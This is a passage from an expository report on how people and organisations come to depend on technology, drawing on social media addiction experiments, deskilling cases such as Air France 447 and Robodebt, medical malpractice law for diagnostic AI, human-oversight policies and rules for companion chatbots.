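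In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) separated the two in an experiment with about 2,000 American adults. Participants installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

To measure habit formation, the researchers offered some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. After the payments stopped, these participants still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes a day less over the three weeks after that. This is evidence of habit formation, because the money alone would have reduced use only while the payments lasted.

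To measure self-control problems, the researchers gave some participants a tool for setting their own daily time limits. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases the user could not override it immediately. Someone who already uses her phone as much as she wants has no reason to restrict herself. Yet 78 per cent set limits that constrained them and kept using them into the final weeks, although nobody paid them to. Use in the group given the tool fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. On average, participants would give up 4.20 dollars to have the tool for three weeks.

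The 22-minute figure understates the effect of self-control problems, because extra use today also increases use later. Allcott and colleagues combined both results in an economic model and estimated that participants would use the apps 48 minutes (31 per cent) less a day if they had no self-control problems. The effect varies widely between people. *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), reports that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent.

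Participants knew that their use was habit-forming but hardly acted on it. They predicted fairly accurately how much less they would use the apps after the payments ended. Those due to receive payments knew three weeks in advance and could have made it easier to use the apps less by cutting down early. They cut down early by only about 12 per cent as much as the economic model predicts for people who take habit fully into account. Warning people that a chatbot is habit-forming may therefore not be enough to change how they use it.

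The 31 per cent figure comes from volunteers in the first months of the coronavirus pandemic, whom the researchers had guided through setting limits. When they reweighted the sample to look more like the US population, the estimate rose. More importantly for the causes of dependence, the experiment did not vary the design of the apps. Companies test how well features such as endless scrolling hold attention, so commercial design may account for part of the 31 per cent, and the figure does not measure how much people would overuse apps designed without that aim.

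People can overuse an app without depending on it. Participants gave up almost an hour a day for less than $2.50, so most could evidently do without that hour. Giving up the apps completely might have been much harder, partly because the people they knew would still have been using them.

### Collective traps

A collective trap is a situation in which each person uses a product because others do, though many would prefer that nobody used it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested for one among more than 1,000 US college students. The researchers asked what payment students would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else carried on. They then asked the same question on the assumption that they would also ask the other participants at the university to deactivate. Finally, they asked how students would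 value a deactivation that included all participants at their university. To encourage honest answers, they told students that they might receive a real offer at a randomly chosen price. Bursztyn and colleagues give these averages in a later brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026):

| Average value of four weeks' deactivation, in dollars | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users wanted to quit alone | 55 | 47 |
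| Payment users wanted if others were also asked to quit | 39 | 37 |
| What users would pay for everyone to quit | 24 | 6 |
| What all students, including non-users, would pay for everyone to quit | 43 | 9 |

Economists usually measure a product's benefit by what people would pay to keep it, or would have to receive to give it up. TikTok is worth 55 dollars a month to its users by that measure, but the third row shows why this does not mean that TikTok makes them better off. A user with average answers would pay 24 dollars for a month in which nobody on campus uses TikTok. If her well-being in such a month is set at zero, it is now minus 24 dollars, and quitting alone would lower it by another 55, to minus 79. The 55 dollars measure how much worse off she would be if she quit while others kept using TikTok. By her own answers, TikTok has made her worse off.

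The usual measure therefore fails when a product harms people who don't use it. The more people join, the worse it is to be left out, and the more each person would pay to stay in. A company can exploit this by making life harder for non-users instead of improving its product. Bursztyn and colleagues mention features that widen the division between people with and without accounts.

The researchers asked users who wanted a general deactivation why they still used the platform. Fear of missing out was the most common main reason, given by 76 per cent of these users for Instagram and 40 per cent for TikTok. For comparison, the researchers asked about Maps, a navigation app with no social features, and only 5 per cent of respondents would have preferred a world without it. People can therefore rely heavily on a product without being in a collective trap.

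The size of the trap is uncertain. About 60 per cent of TikTok users put a negative value on the app when researchers asked about a campus-wide break, but only 33 per cent said they would rather live in a world without it. For Instagram, 46 per cent put a negative value on the app and 57 per cent preferred a world without it. Students may have had good reasons to answer the two questions differently, because a month's break on one campus is not the same as abolishing an app. College students may also worry more about missing out than older people do.

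Donaldson (2026), in *How do social media platforms trap users in networks*, describes research that attributes people's continued use of these platforms to social pressure rather than addiction. The two can reinforce each other. When one person uses an app more than she intended, her friends have more reason to open it, and habit keeps them there. A person with a self-control problem can set a time limit on her own phone, but someone in a collective trap gains little unless others act with her. Allcott and colleagues give the example of Wait Until 8th, an American pledge by parents not to give their children smartphones before the end of eighth grade, when most are about 14. The pledge takes effect only when at least ten families in the same school grade have signed, so no child has to be the only one without a phone.

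### Whether AI assistants work the same way

The research on social media measured how much people use apps and what they would pay, while the main worry about AI assistants is what people can still do without them. Evidence from people who call themselves dependent on AI suggests that social media and AI assistants may create dependence in different ways. *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, discussed earlier, surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used a chatbot at least once a week. The 74 who considered themselves dependent used chatbots more often, with a typical score of 5 on a seven-point frequency scale, compared with 3 for the rest. When participants explained dependence in their own words, they described constant use, saving effort and handing over tasks.

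Yet these 74 did not score as dependent on existing questionnaires, which draw largely on clinical ideas of addiction. The study concludes that the questionnaires do not capture what young adults mean by dependence, though some participants may have used the word loosely. The other answers fit the study's explanation better. The dependent group typically rated using chatbots to manage their feelings 2 out of 5, but using them to improve their abilities 5 out of 5. This looks less like compulsive scrolling than like Huang and Vishnoi's model, in which people delegate because the AI does the job well. The survey does not show that AI had reduced anyone's skill, since people with less confidence in their abilities may also be more likely to use chatbots and to call themselves dependent.

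Researchers should therefore not apply the finding that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use to AI assistants without new evidence. A social media feed never ends, but a user who asks a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet usually stops when the spreadsheet works. Self-control problems are probably less important for that kind of use than for AI companions, where conversation is the purpose. They could still matter for learning, because a student may intend on Sunday to do her own homework and then ask a chatbot for the answers on Wednesday night. Researchers could repeat Allcott and colleagues' experiment by offering students a setting that makes a chatbot give only hints and that takes a day to switch off. If many students chose the setting and kept it on, that would be good evidence that they delegate more than they want to.

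Collective traps may also work differently with AI. A chatbot can draft a letter just as well if none of the user's friends has one, so people don't need it to avoid missing their friends' news. But classmates' use can still hurt a student if her teacher marks essays against each other. Bursztyn and colleagues' method could test this. Researchers would ask students how much they would need to be paid to give up AI alone for a term, and how much they would need, or would pay, for the whole class to give it up. If they would need much less money to quit together, that would show that others' use puts pressure on them. It would be a collective trap only if many students would pay for everyone to stop. Students might need less money to quit together and still be glad that AI exists, as most people are glad of navigation apps.

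Lost skill is another reason to be careful about using willingness to pay as a measure of a product's value. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, someone with a skill of 0.5 gains nothing by delegating to an AI that is equally good. If her skill falls to 0.2, delegating a task reduces its shortfall from 0.64 to 0.25. She would now pay for the AI's help, although it is no better than before. A company might report her subscription as proof of the product's value, even though she subscribes partly because she has lost skill.

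A lack of skill also makes an AI trap harder to leave than one based on social media alone. If a whole campus gave up TikTok, the pressure to use it would disappear because nobody would be missing out. Students who gave up AI together after years of using it in class would not be at a disadvantage to one another either, but they would still have to learn to write essays.

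## How organisations come to depend on automated decisions

An organisation can lose a skill without anyone forgetting it, because the people who have it can leave. If an insurer's two best claims assessors retire, the insurer can no longer do what they did. But it can hire a replacement, and so may recover the skill faster than a student could relearn it, provided that other employers have kept training assessors. Managers' decisions about targets, hiring and training therefore largely determine whether an organisation becomes dependent on a system, but few managers consider dependence when making them.

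### From an aid to the only way of working

Many organisations seem to become dependent in the following steps, though the evidence comes mostly from case studies and cannot show how many go through all of them:

| What happens | Who usually decides | What the organisation rewards them for |
|---|---|---|
| Staff get a system as an optional aid | A head of department or a purchasing team | Faster work at a low price |
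| Targets and staffing plans assume that everyone uses it | Senior managers and the finance department | Lower costs or higher output this year |
| Experienced staff leave and nobody replaces them | Team leaders | Staying within budget |
| Nobody can run the old procedure any more | No one | No reward, because the old procedure is nobody's job |

Managers at the Finnish accounting office approved the software and the training budget, but nobody proposed that the firm lose the ability to reconcile depreciation by hand.

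Once targets assume that everyone uses the system, working without it starts to look like a fault. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of what workers need from AI at work, describes workplaces where the AI's output set expectations and workers had to justify departing from it. Managers saw departures as disruptive to colleagues whose tasks depended on the work, while workers often thought mainly of their own task. Both views are reasonable, but they leave little room for someone who wants to do a case by hand to stay in practice.

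A firm can also run out of experienced staff without dismissing anyone. Ghosh and colleagues point out that new graduates used to gain expertise by summarising and writing first drafts, but chatbots now do much of this work, so firms have fewer openings for graduates. Those who are hired may learn less. *Resume-ing Control* (2026), an interview study of recruiters who use generative AI, found that some junior recruiters feared parts of the job or felt unable to do them. One recruiter's team had judged candidates by an AI-written scoring guide that nobody had reviewed, and ranked them badly as a result.

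Even an organisation with skilled staff may be unable to return to its old procedure. Like the bank that screens its payments by machine, it may have taken on more work than its staff could do by hand.

### Why a manager may choose what the organisation would reject

Suppose the head of a claims office can keep two assessors who handle some claims by hand, at a cost of $100,000 a year. Each year there is a 5 per cent chance that the claims software fails for several weeks. A failure would cost the insurer $3 million without the assessors, but $500,000 if they could keep urgent claims moving. The expected loss is $150,000 a year without them and $25,000 with them, so keeping them saves the insurer an average of $125,000 a year, more than they cost.

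But the head of the office expects to move on after three years, and the software has an 86 per cent chance of running that long without failing. If her bonus depends on her budget, dismissing the assessors will probably benefit her, and her successor will have to deal with any failure. A failure after she leaves would also do more damage, because more of the people who remember how to assess a claim will have left by then. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) argues that early optimism about AI's efficiency often hides such slow changes in workers' expertise.

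The insurer could correct her incentive by charging the expected loss to her budget, but it would need to know how likely a failure is and how much one would cost without the assessors. The Finnish firm learned the consequences of losing its program only after replacing it.

Junior staff have their own reasons to follow the system. A claims officer who accepts a wrong recommendation can point to the software her employer bought. If she overrules it and is wrong, she has to defend her own judgement, and if she is right, probably nobody will notice the loss she prevented.

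Some workplaces discourage AI use. In an experiment reported in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers relied less on AI recommendations when evaluators could see how much they used them, and their accuracy fell from 79.1 to 76.4 per cent. Evaluators penalised workers slightly more for adopting three extra AI recommendations than for giving one wrong answer. People who want to look skilled may therefore avoid a system that would help them. This pressure probably reverses once an employer makes using the system official procedure, because refusing then looks like disobedience.

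### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) applies the idea to human operators who take the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over the system. This shields the technology from blame.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not work without their readings, so the pilots had to fly by hand, without the usual automatic protection against dangerous manoeuvres. One of them raised the nose, and the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, and the crew had time to do this. But the controls did not let either pilot feel what the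 other was doing. The stall warning also stopped when the nose was far too high, and came back whenever a pilot began to lower it. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

French investigators listed the aircraft's feedback to the crew and the crew's training among the causes, but American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this aircraft. The two junior pilots had done most of their flying in Airbuses, where crews spend more time monitoring systems than flying by hand, and some accounts blame deskilling for their failure to recover. The airline and the manufacturer had far more influence over these factors than the pilots did.

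When the public blames the operator for a failure, the people who chose to depend on automation bear fewer of the consequences. A manager who cuts training saves money immediately and may escape criticism if an operator later fails in an emergency.

Workers may still be fairly safe from blame while they follow a working system, but they may be badly exposed once they have to take over. The operators in Elish's main cases were not following a system. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators misread confusing instruments and overrode an automatic safety system. Part of the reactor core melted, and newspapers blamed human error. On Flight 447, the autopilot had disconnected, so the pilots had to fly the plane themselves.

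Elish chose a few famous accidents and looked at how the press and the public assign blame, not at legal liability. In her counterexample, the press blamed the computer when the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians could not see that anything was wrong, and inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the public heard about it. She also accepts that automation has made flying much safer overall.

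### Employers that require AI use

Some employers now require their staff to use AI. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) mention in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* that Shopify made effective AI use a basic expectation of every employee and that Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools. Their study followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review before it is merged into the product.

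The company reached the target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Output hardly changed when the officer announced the target, but each developer's output rose when they began using AI and kept rising as they used it more. After allowing for changes that affected everyone, He and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5. The figure is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

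The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human colleague fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with any comment from a reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

This is good evidence that an organisation can quickly rebuild its targets and procedures around AI, but it does not show that the company now needs AI. He and colleagues did not measure developers' skill or have them work without AI. The company also retired Cursor, one of its two main AI coding tools, during the study, and output kept rising, so it did not depend on that supplier. A greater risk is that the company's staff no longer understand the product. By the end of the study, AI had written about 90 per cent of pull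 requests, and the codebase had grown from about 4 million to 6.5 million lines. If the AI became unavailable, developers would have to maintain a lot of code that nobody at the company had read. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, but this measure would not detect a loss of understanding.

Public software projects show a weaker version of the same pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations and found that humans reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests without signs of AI. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with such signs. Weighting the results by contributor removes the gap, so a few very active people probably account for it.

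Requiring people to use a system can also lead them to use it without relying on it. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines a Chinese medical-device company that gave about 5,000 employees an AI assistant in March 2025. Only 14.8 per cent tried it in the first month. The chief executive's office then required everyone to send it at least 200 queries a month and threatened a fine of about 2 per cent of average monthly pay for repeatedly falling short. By the end of June, 59 per cent had tried it. But 12 per cent of active users' monthly totals were exactly 200, and 31 per cent of queries were repeats or unrelated to work.

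From July, some branches halved the target of 200 while others kept it, so Gong and colleagues could compare them. The lower target cut queries by about 29 per employee a month, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90 per cent of the fall. Sales per salesperson rose by about 7 per cent, though the sales figures came from only eight branches. Many of these employees were evidently not relying on the assistant at all, but a manager who saw only the totals might think the assistant was doing much of their work and cut staff. Headquarters had not looked at what employees were asking when it lowered the target.

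### Robodebt: the software and the rules

Government agencies make decisions about people who cannot go elsewhere. From 2015 to 2019, Australia ran a scheme, now known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments it believed people had received by mistake. A later government set up a Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry, which reported in 2023. That government counts more than 500,000 victims in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Mothers told the inquiry about children who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

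People on benefits had to report their income every fortnight. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* explains that the Robodebt scheme checked these reports against tax records by averaging a person's income over the year. Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income for the other half. Her average is $1,000 a fortnight, so she seems to have hidden $1,000 in every fortnight on benefits.

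The software calculated the debts and sent out the notices. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Commission's finding that, in one phase, there was "no meaningful human intervention" in either task. The program followed fixed rules, and the Commission noted that it could not depart from them (quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*).

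Officials and ministers were responsible for the rest. The social services department received legal advice in November 2014 that averaging did not comply with the legislation. According to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings*, there is no evidence that it passed this advice on at the time to the human services department, which was designing the scheme. The government adopted the scheme as a budget measure in 2015. *Robodebt*, by the Australian Greens, a party critical of the scheme, puts the suggested savings at $1.5 billion. People had to prove that they did not owe the money. They could appeal, and tribunals repeatedly rejected averaging, but its use continued. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, notes that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, yet the government continued to raise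 debts by averaging alone until November 2019.

Anton van den Hengel, who directs an AI research centre in Adelaide, argued in the Centre for Augmented Reasoning's *Robodebt Needed More AI, Not Less* (2023) that the scheme used no AI and merely applied human decisions at scale. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* reports that the Commission, however, found "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm. Both can be right. Averaging explains why individual debts were wrong, since a clerk who averaged the woman's income would have reached the same false debt as the software, and the software would not have done this harm if it had used her actual income for each fortnight.

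The software does more to explain why so many people were harmed. According to the Greens' page, the government sent 20,000 notices a week at the peak in 2017. If a clerk could finish ten cases a day, that would take 400 full-time clerks, and their wages would have reduced the savings that made the scheme attractive. Some clerks would probably also have asked for payslips or questioned the results, though Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* observes that many people saw the scheme's flaws and still did not challenge its results. Clerks under the same rules would probably have harmed people in the same way, but far fewer of them.

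Robodebt is weaker evidence of dependence. The government could stop raising debts based solely on averaged income when it decided to, so it still controlled the decision and could do without the software. The harm lasted for years because the people who could have stopped the scheme chose to continue it.

### Keeping manual practice on purpose

Airlines pay to maintain a skill that their pilots seldom need. Pilots practise emergencies in simulators, and some airlines also have them fly parts of ordinary flights by hand. If an airline with 1,000 pilots added one four-hour simulator session a year for each pair, it would need 2,000 hours of simulator time, as well as instructors, and would lose up to 1,000 pilot working days. Flying by hand on ordinary flights is cheaper, but it gives the crew more to do and increases the risk of error.

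The practice also has to resemble the emergency. The crew of Flight 447 needed to recover from a stall at high altitude, without the automatic protections and with misleading warnings. Landing by hand in good weather would probably not have prepared them for that.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend similar measures for people who supervise AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own. Employers would have staff regularly do the underlying task without AI, plant known errors in the AI's work to see whether reviewers catch them, and drop output targets that discourage careful checking. Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could use the planted errors for surveillance. They base their proposals on earlier research and have not tested them as a package.

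Working without AI at regular intervals might reduce output only moderately. Suppose the software company with the doubling target had its developers work without AI for one week in every thirteen. If AI makes them 1.5 times as productive, the company would lose a third of that week's output, or about 2.6 per cent of the quarter's. If AI makes them twice as productive, it would lose about 3.8 per cent of the quarter's output. A chief technology officer who had promised to double output might still refuse to accept that loss. These figures assume that developers can work as well without AI as they did before they had it. If output in the first such week fell by much more than half, the company would have good reason to think that it had become dependent.

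## How law and regulation increase or limit dependence

A software company whose developers work without AI for a week loses some output. A hospital that asked its radiologists to do the same would also risk lawsuits. If one of them missed a tumour that the switched-off system would have found, the patient's lawyer would ask why it was off. The hospital might then decide that practising without AI is too risky, even if it could easily manage the lost time.

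### How malpractice law could leave few people able to check the machine

Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019), in *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, argue that American law will push medicine into depending on diagnostic AI once the AI is clearly better than doctors. Their argument has five steps:

1. A doctor is negligent if she gives worse care than a reasonably competent colleague would.
2. Once a system diagnoses better than doctors do, a competent colleague would use it. A doctor who ignores or overrules it, and is wrong, will probably lose in court.
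3. Hospitals will therefore buy the system and, to recover the cost, employ fewer specialists.
4. Fewer specialists will train, and those who remain will have too many cases to review each one carefully.
5. Medicine will then depend on a system that few people can check.

The history of medical technology supports the second step. In 1910 a Washington state court would not decide a case against the defendant just because no X-ray had been taken, since witnesses said that doctors took X-rays only as a matter of extreme care. By 1961 the state's courts clearly required X-rays for injuries. Automated defibrillators became standard for first responders about ten years after the first articles on their clinical use. AI could spread faster, because a hospital can send its scans to a computer elsewhere instead of installing a new machine.

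Courts can also keep a technology in use after the evidence for it has weakened. Early studies suggested that electronically monitoring the baby's heartbeat would halve deaths during labour and cases of cerebral palsy. Later studies undermined those predictions, but patients kept winning malpractice cases, and American hospitals use the monitors in about 85 per cent of births.

The third and fourth steps depend on money as much as on law. At first a hospital pays for both the system and the doctors who check it, so its costs rise. It can save money only by having each doctor check more cases, until she can catch little more than absurd mistakes. She remains liable for the mistakes she misses, which puts her in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Froomkin and colleagues also worry that if most of the diagnoses on record come from machines, later systems will learn the machines' consistent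 errors as normal practice.

It is less certain that doctors will stop training as radiologists. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools "should stop training radiologists now", and a survey of Canadian medical students found that fear of AI discouraged many from choosing the specialty. But in the 2017–18 round of American hospital placements, radiology had its highest share of applicants since 2010.

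Froomkin and colleagues concede that low prices alone could bring about much the same change. Malpractice law is therefore an important cause only where hospitals would otherwise have kept their specialists despite the expense. Comparing American states could show whether the law matters in this way. In some states, doctors can still defend themselves by showing that they did what most of their colleagues do, which protects doctors who don't use AI until most others use it. If hospitals in these states kept more specialists than hospitals elsewhere with the same software and similar budgets, the law would be the likely reason.

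### How mock jurors judge a doctor who overruled the AI

The second step also assumes that jurors will blame a doctor for disagreeing with a machine. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public read about a radiologist who had missed something on a scan and was now facing a lawsuit. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about AI. In one of the two cases, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain, with these results:

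| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake every time, so the differences come from what participants knew about the AI. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, suspects that people think of AI as magic that is always right, which would explain why participants were more lenient once they knew the AI's error rate.

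A second experiment varied how the radiologist worked. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026), 282 mock jurors read about the same missed bleed, which the AI had flagged. Nearly 75 per cent thought the radiologist had failed in his duty to the patient when he had looked at the scan only once, after the AI's warning. The share was 53 per cent when he had also read the scan before seeing the AI's result.

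A hospital could reduce its legal risk by requiring radiologists to read a scan before seeing the AI's answer. The same rule could preserve their skill, because it gives them practice reading scans unaided, but the hospital would have to pay for the extra reading time.

Radiologists also face pressure to defer to AI mainly when it flags a problem. A radiologist who finds a bleed that the AI missed has helped the patient and gives nobody a reason to sue, but if she dismisses an AI warning and is wrong, the warning will count against her. Grayson Baird, who worked on both studies, says that this discourages radiologists from disagreeing with AI, and that patients suffer unnecessary tests and anxiety as a result. Liability may thus lead radiologists to accept too many of the AI's warnings while still examining scans themselves.

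Treatment decisions show a similar but weaker pattern. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's advice and harmed the patient. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and Germany. A cancer patient received either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy, with or against the AI's recommendation. The 1,202 Americans rated how reasonable the decision was on a scale from 1 to 7:

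| Dose the patient received | AI had recommended it | AI had advised the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Whichever dose a doctor chose, the doctor scored 0.42 points higher if the AI had recommended it. When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, accepting and rejecting its advice scored almost the same (5.16 and 5.03), because either choice meant departing from the AI's advice or from normal practice. All four averages are above the midpoint of 4, so participants tended to see even the least popular choice as reasonable.

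German courts usually rely on experts they appoint, so Tacconelli and colleagues also asked 248 German doctors. The doctors rated the standard dose at 6.03 when the AI had recommended it and 5.79 when it had not, a difference that could be due to chance. For the nonstandard dose, the AI's support made a significant difference. Experts judging a doctor's decision may therefore also give AI advice some weight, at least when the doctor departs from normal practice.

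These experiments support the claim that the law rewards deference, but they measured only what people thought of invented cases. Most real malpractice claims settle before trial. According to AJMC (2026), a journal on managed health care, the 282-person study cannot predict real outcomes, and nobody knows whether a double reading would protect a radiologist when the AI also misses the problem. None of the experiments measured whether doctors defer more because they fear a lawsuit, or whether they lose skill as a result.

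### Services that people have to use online

The law can create dependence much more directly by removing the alternative. Since November 2014, Danish residents aged 15 and over have had to receive letters from public authorities in a digital mailbox, unless they obtain an exemption. In Britain, EU citizens who gained the right to stay after Brexit have no card to prove it and must use a government website to show employers their status. Someone locked out of their account may struggle to start a job, even though they still have the legal right to work.

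The law can make people depend on a digital system even if they haven't lost any skills and the system is no better than paper. In Denmark, the same authority sends letters on paper to people with an exemption and to a digital mailbox for others, so a legal rule decides who depends on the mailbox. But the right to paper letters is only useful if the authority keeps enough staff to handle paper. An authority that deals with a few hundred paper cases a year may do so slowly and badly, and people may then give up their exemptions.

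### Whether a duty to keep a human in charge works

Froomkin and colleagues want the law to require doctors to take a meaningful part in diagnosis, even when machines are better at it. They accept that this would be expensive, because hospitals would have to pay for both doctors and machines. Many governments similarly require an official to oversee what an algorithm recommends when they make their own decisions.

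*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that they rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee the algorithms. Research suggests that people often can't, because they accept wrong recommendations and also overrule correct ones. Rules meant to restrain these systems then make doubtful ones easier to introduce, because an agency can promise that a human will check the system. When something goes wrong, both the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

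Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions with an algorithm, and 1,000 of them are wrong. Its officials catch one error in ten, which leaves 900, but they also overrule 2 per cent of the 9,000 correct decisions, which adds 180. The total is now 1,080 wrong decisions, more than if nobody had checked. If the officials caught half the errors and still wrongly overruled 180 decisions, the total would be 680. A rule requiring officials to check decisions can therefore increase or reduce errors, depending on how well they check.

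This is why defenders of oversight say that it can work if officials have enough time, training and authority. Green sees limits to what training and better design can achieve. He would instead require an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the kind of oversight it proposes. The public could then review the plan and reject it. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency, although the agency could still run its tests with well-rested officials and then double their workload.

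A manageable workload may well be the hardest condition to maintain. At the software company with the doubling target, human review became rarer and reviewers commented less as the number of code changes grew. A law requiring a human signature on every change would have made human review more common, but it would not necessarily have led reviewers to comment more.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 goes further than most of the policies Green criticised. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output), disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

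The Act therefore addresses part of Green's criticism. But someone can know about automation bias and still be subject to it, just as the social media users in Allcott and colleagues' experiment knew their use was habit-forming and hardly acted on that knowledge. Article 14 also does not require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch.

The article does not apply yet, so nobody can say how well it works. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and welfare decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

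Oversight might also limit dependence even when it catches few errors. If a hospital must employ radiologists to check the AI, somebody has to train them, and they could take over if the hospital withdrew the system. Green's argument is about the quality of decisions, so it doesn't cover this benefit. But a radiologist who only approves the machine's reports will gradually lose the ability to replace it. To preserve that ability, the law would need to require radiologists to read some scans unaided, as well as sign reports.

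### Rules for companion chatbots

Some recent laws regulate emotional dependence on AI directly. Five Chinese government bodies issued rules on human-like AI services in April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. According to the Japanese translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), they cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to offer continuous emotional interaction. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) had noted that the draft might apply only to AI companions or to almost every chatbot. The word "continuous" suggests the narrower reading, since a chatbot that fixes spreadsheets offers little emotional interaction.

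China's final rules on anthropomorphic AI include measures against addiction and extra protection for minors and elderly people, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence* reports that providers must also give users a convenient way to leave the service, and must promptly identify and respond to risks that users face. The draft rules were more specific about reliance. According to CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI*, they would have required a reminder that the user was talking to an AI if the user showed signs of excessive reliance, and another after two hours of continuous use.

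California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, concentrates on deception and self-harm. A company must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If it knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. An earlier version of the bill would have stopped companies from using unpredictable rewards to keep people talking, but legislators removed that part.

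Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, contrasts the philosophy behind China's draft with that behind the laws in California and New York. In Xin's reading, the American laws treat AI as a neutral tool, let users decide how close to get to it, and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China's draft treats users as vulnerable in relationships with AI and regulates the relationships themselves. The contrast is real, but Xin slightly overstates it, since California's reminders to take a break also apply to young people who are in no danger of harming themselves.

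Both approaches leave the commercial incentive mostly in place, since a company may still train a companion on users' approval and earn more when they stay. Reminders also rely on users to resist a product they have come to want, so they seem unlikely to help the most attached users much. A tool that enforces limits users set themselves, like the one Allcott and colleagues tested on phones, might do more, at least for users who want to cut down. An easy exit makes leaving more convenient, but attached users stay because they would miss the companion.

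The Chinese rules may already have changed what people can use. In July 2026, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba planned to disable human-like custom agents as the rules approached. The companies could still build such agents, so the reason seems to be legal rather than technical. A company that withdraws a product under a general rule, unlike one that pauses voluntarily, need not fear that its rivals will keep selling theirs. Users may have moved to other products, however, so this is not evidence that anyone became less dependent.

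### Lawsuits over addictive design

US courts are deciding whether companies are liable for designs that keep people using a product. Families, school districts and states have brought thousands of claims against social media companies over harm to young users. The companies have relied on Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. In November 2023, a federal judge in California allowed claims about weak parental controls and accounts that are hard to delete. She blocked claims that endless feeds and attention-holding algorithms were defective products, although these are the features most closely linked to compulsive use.

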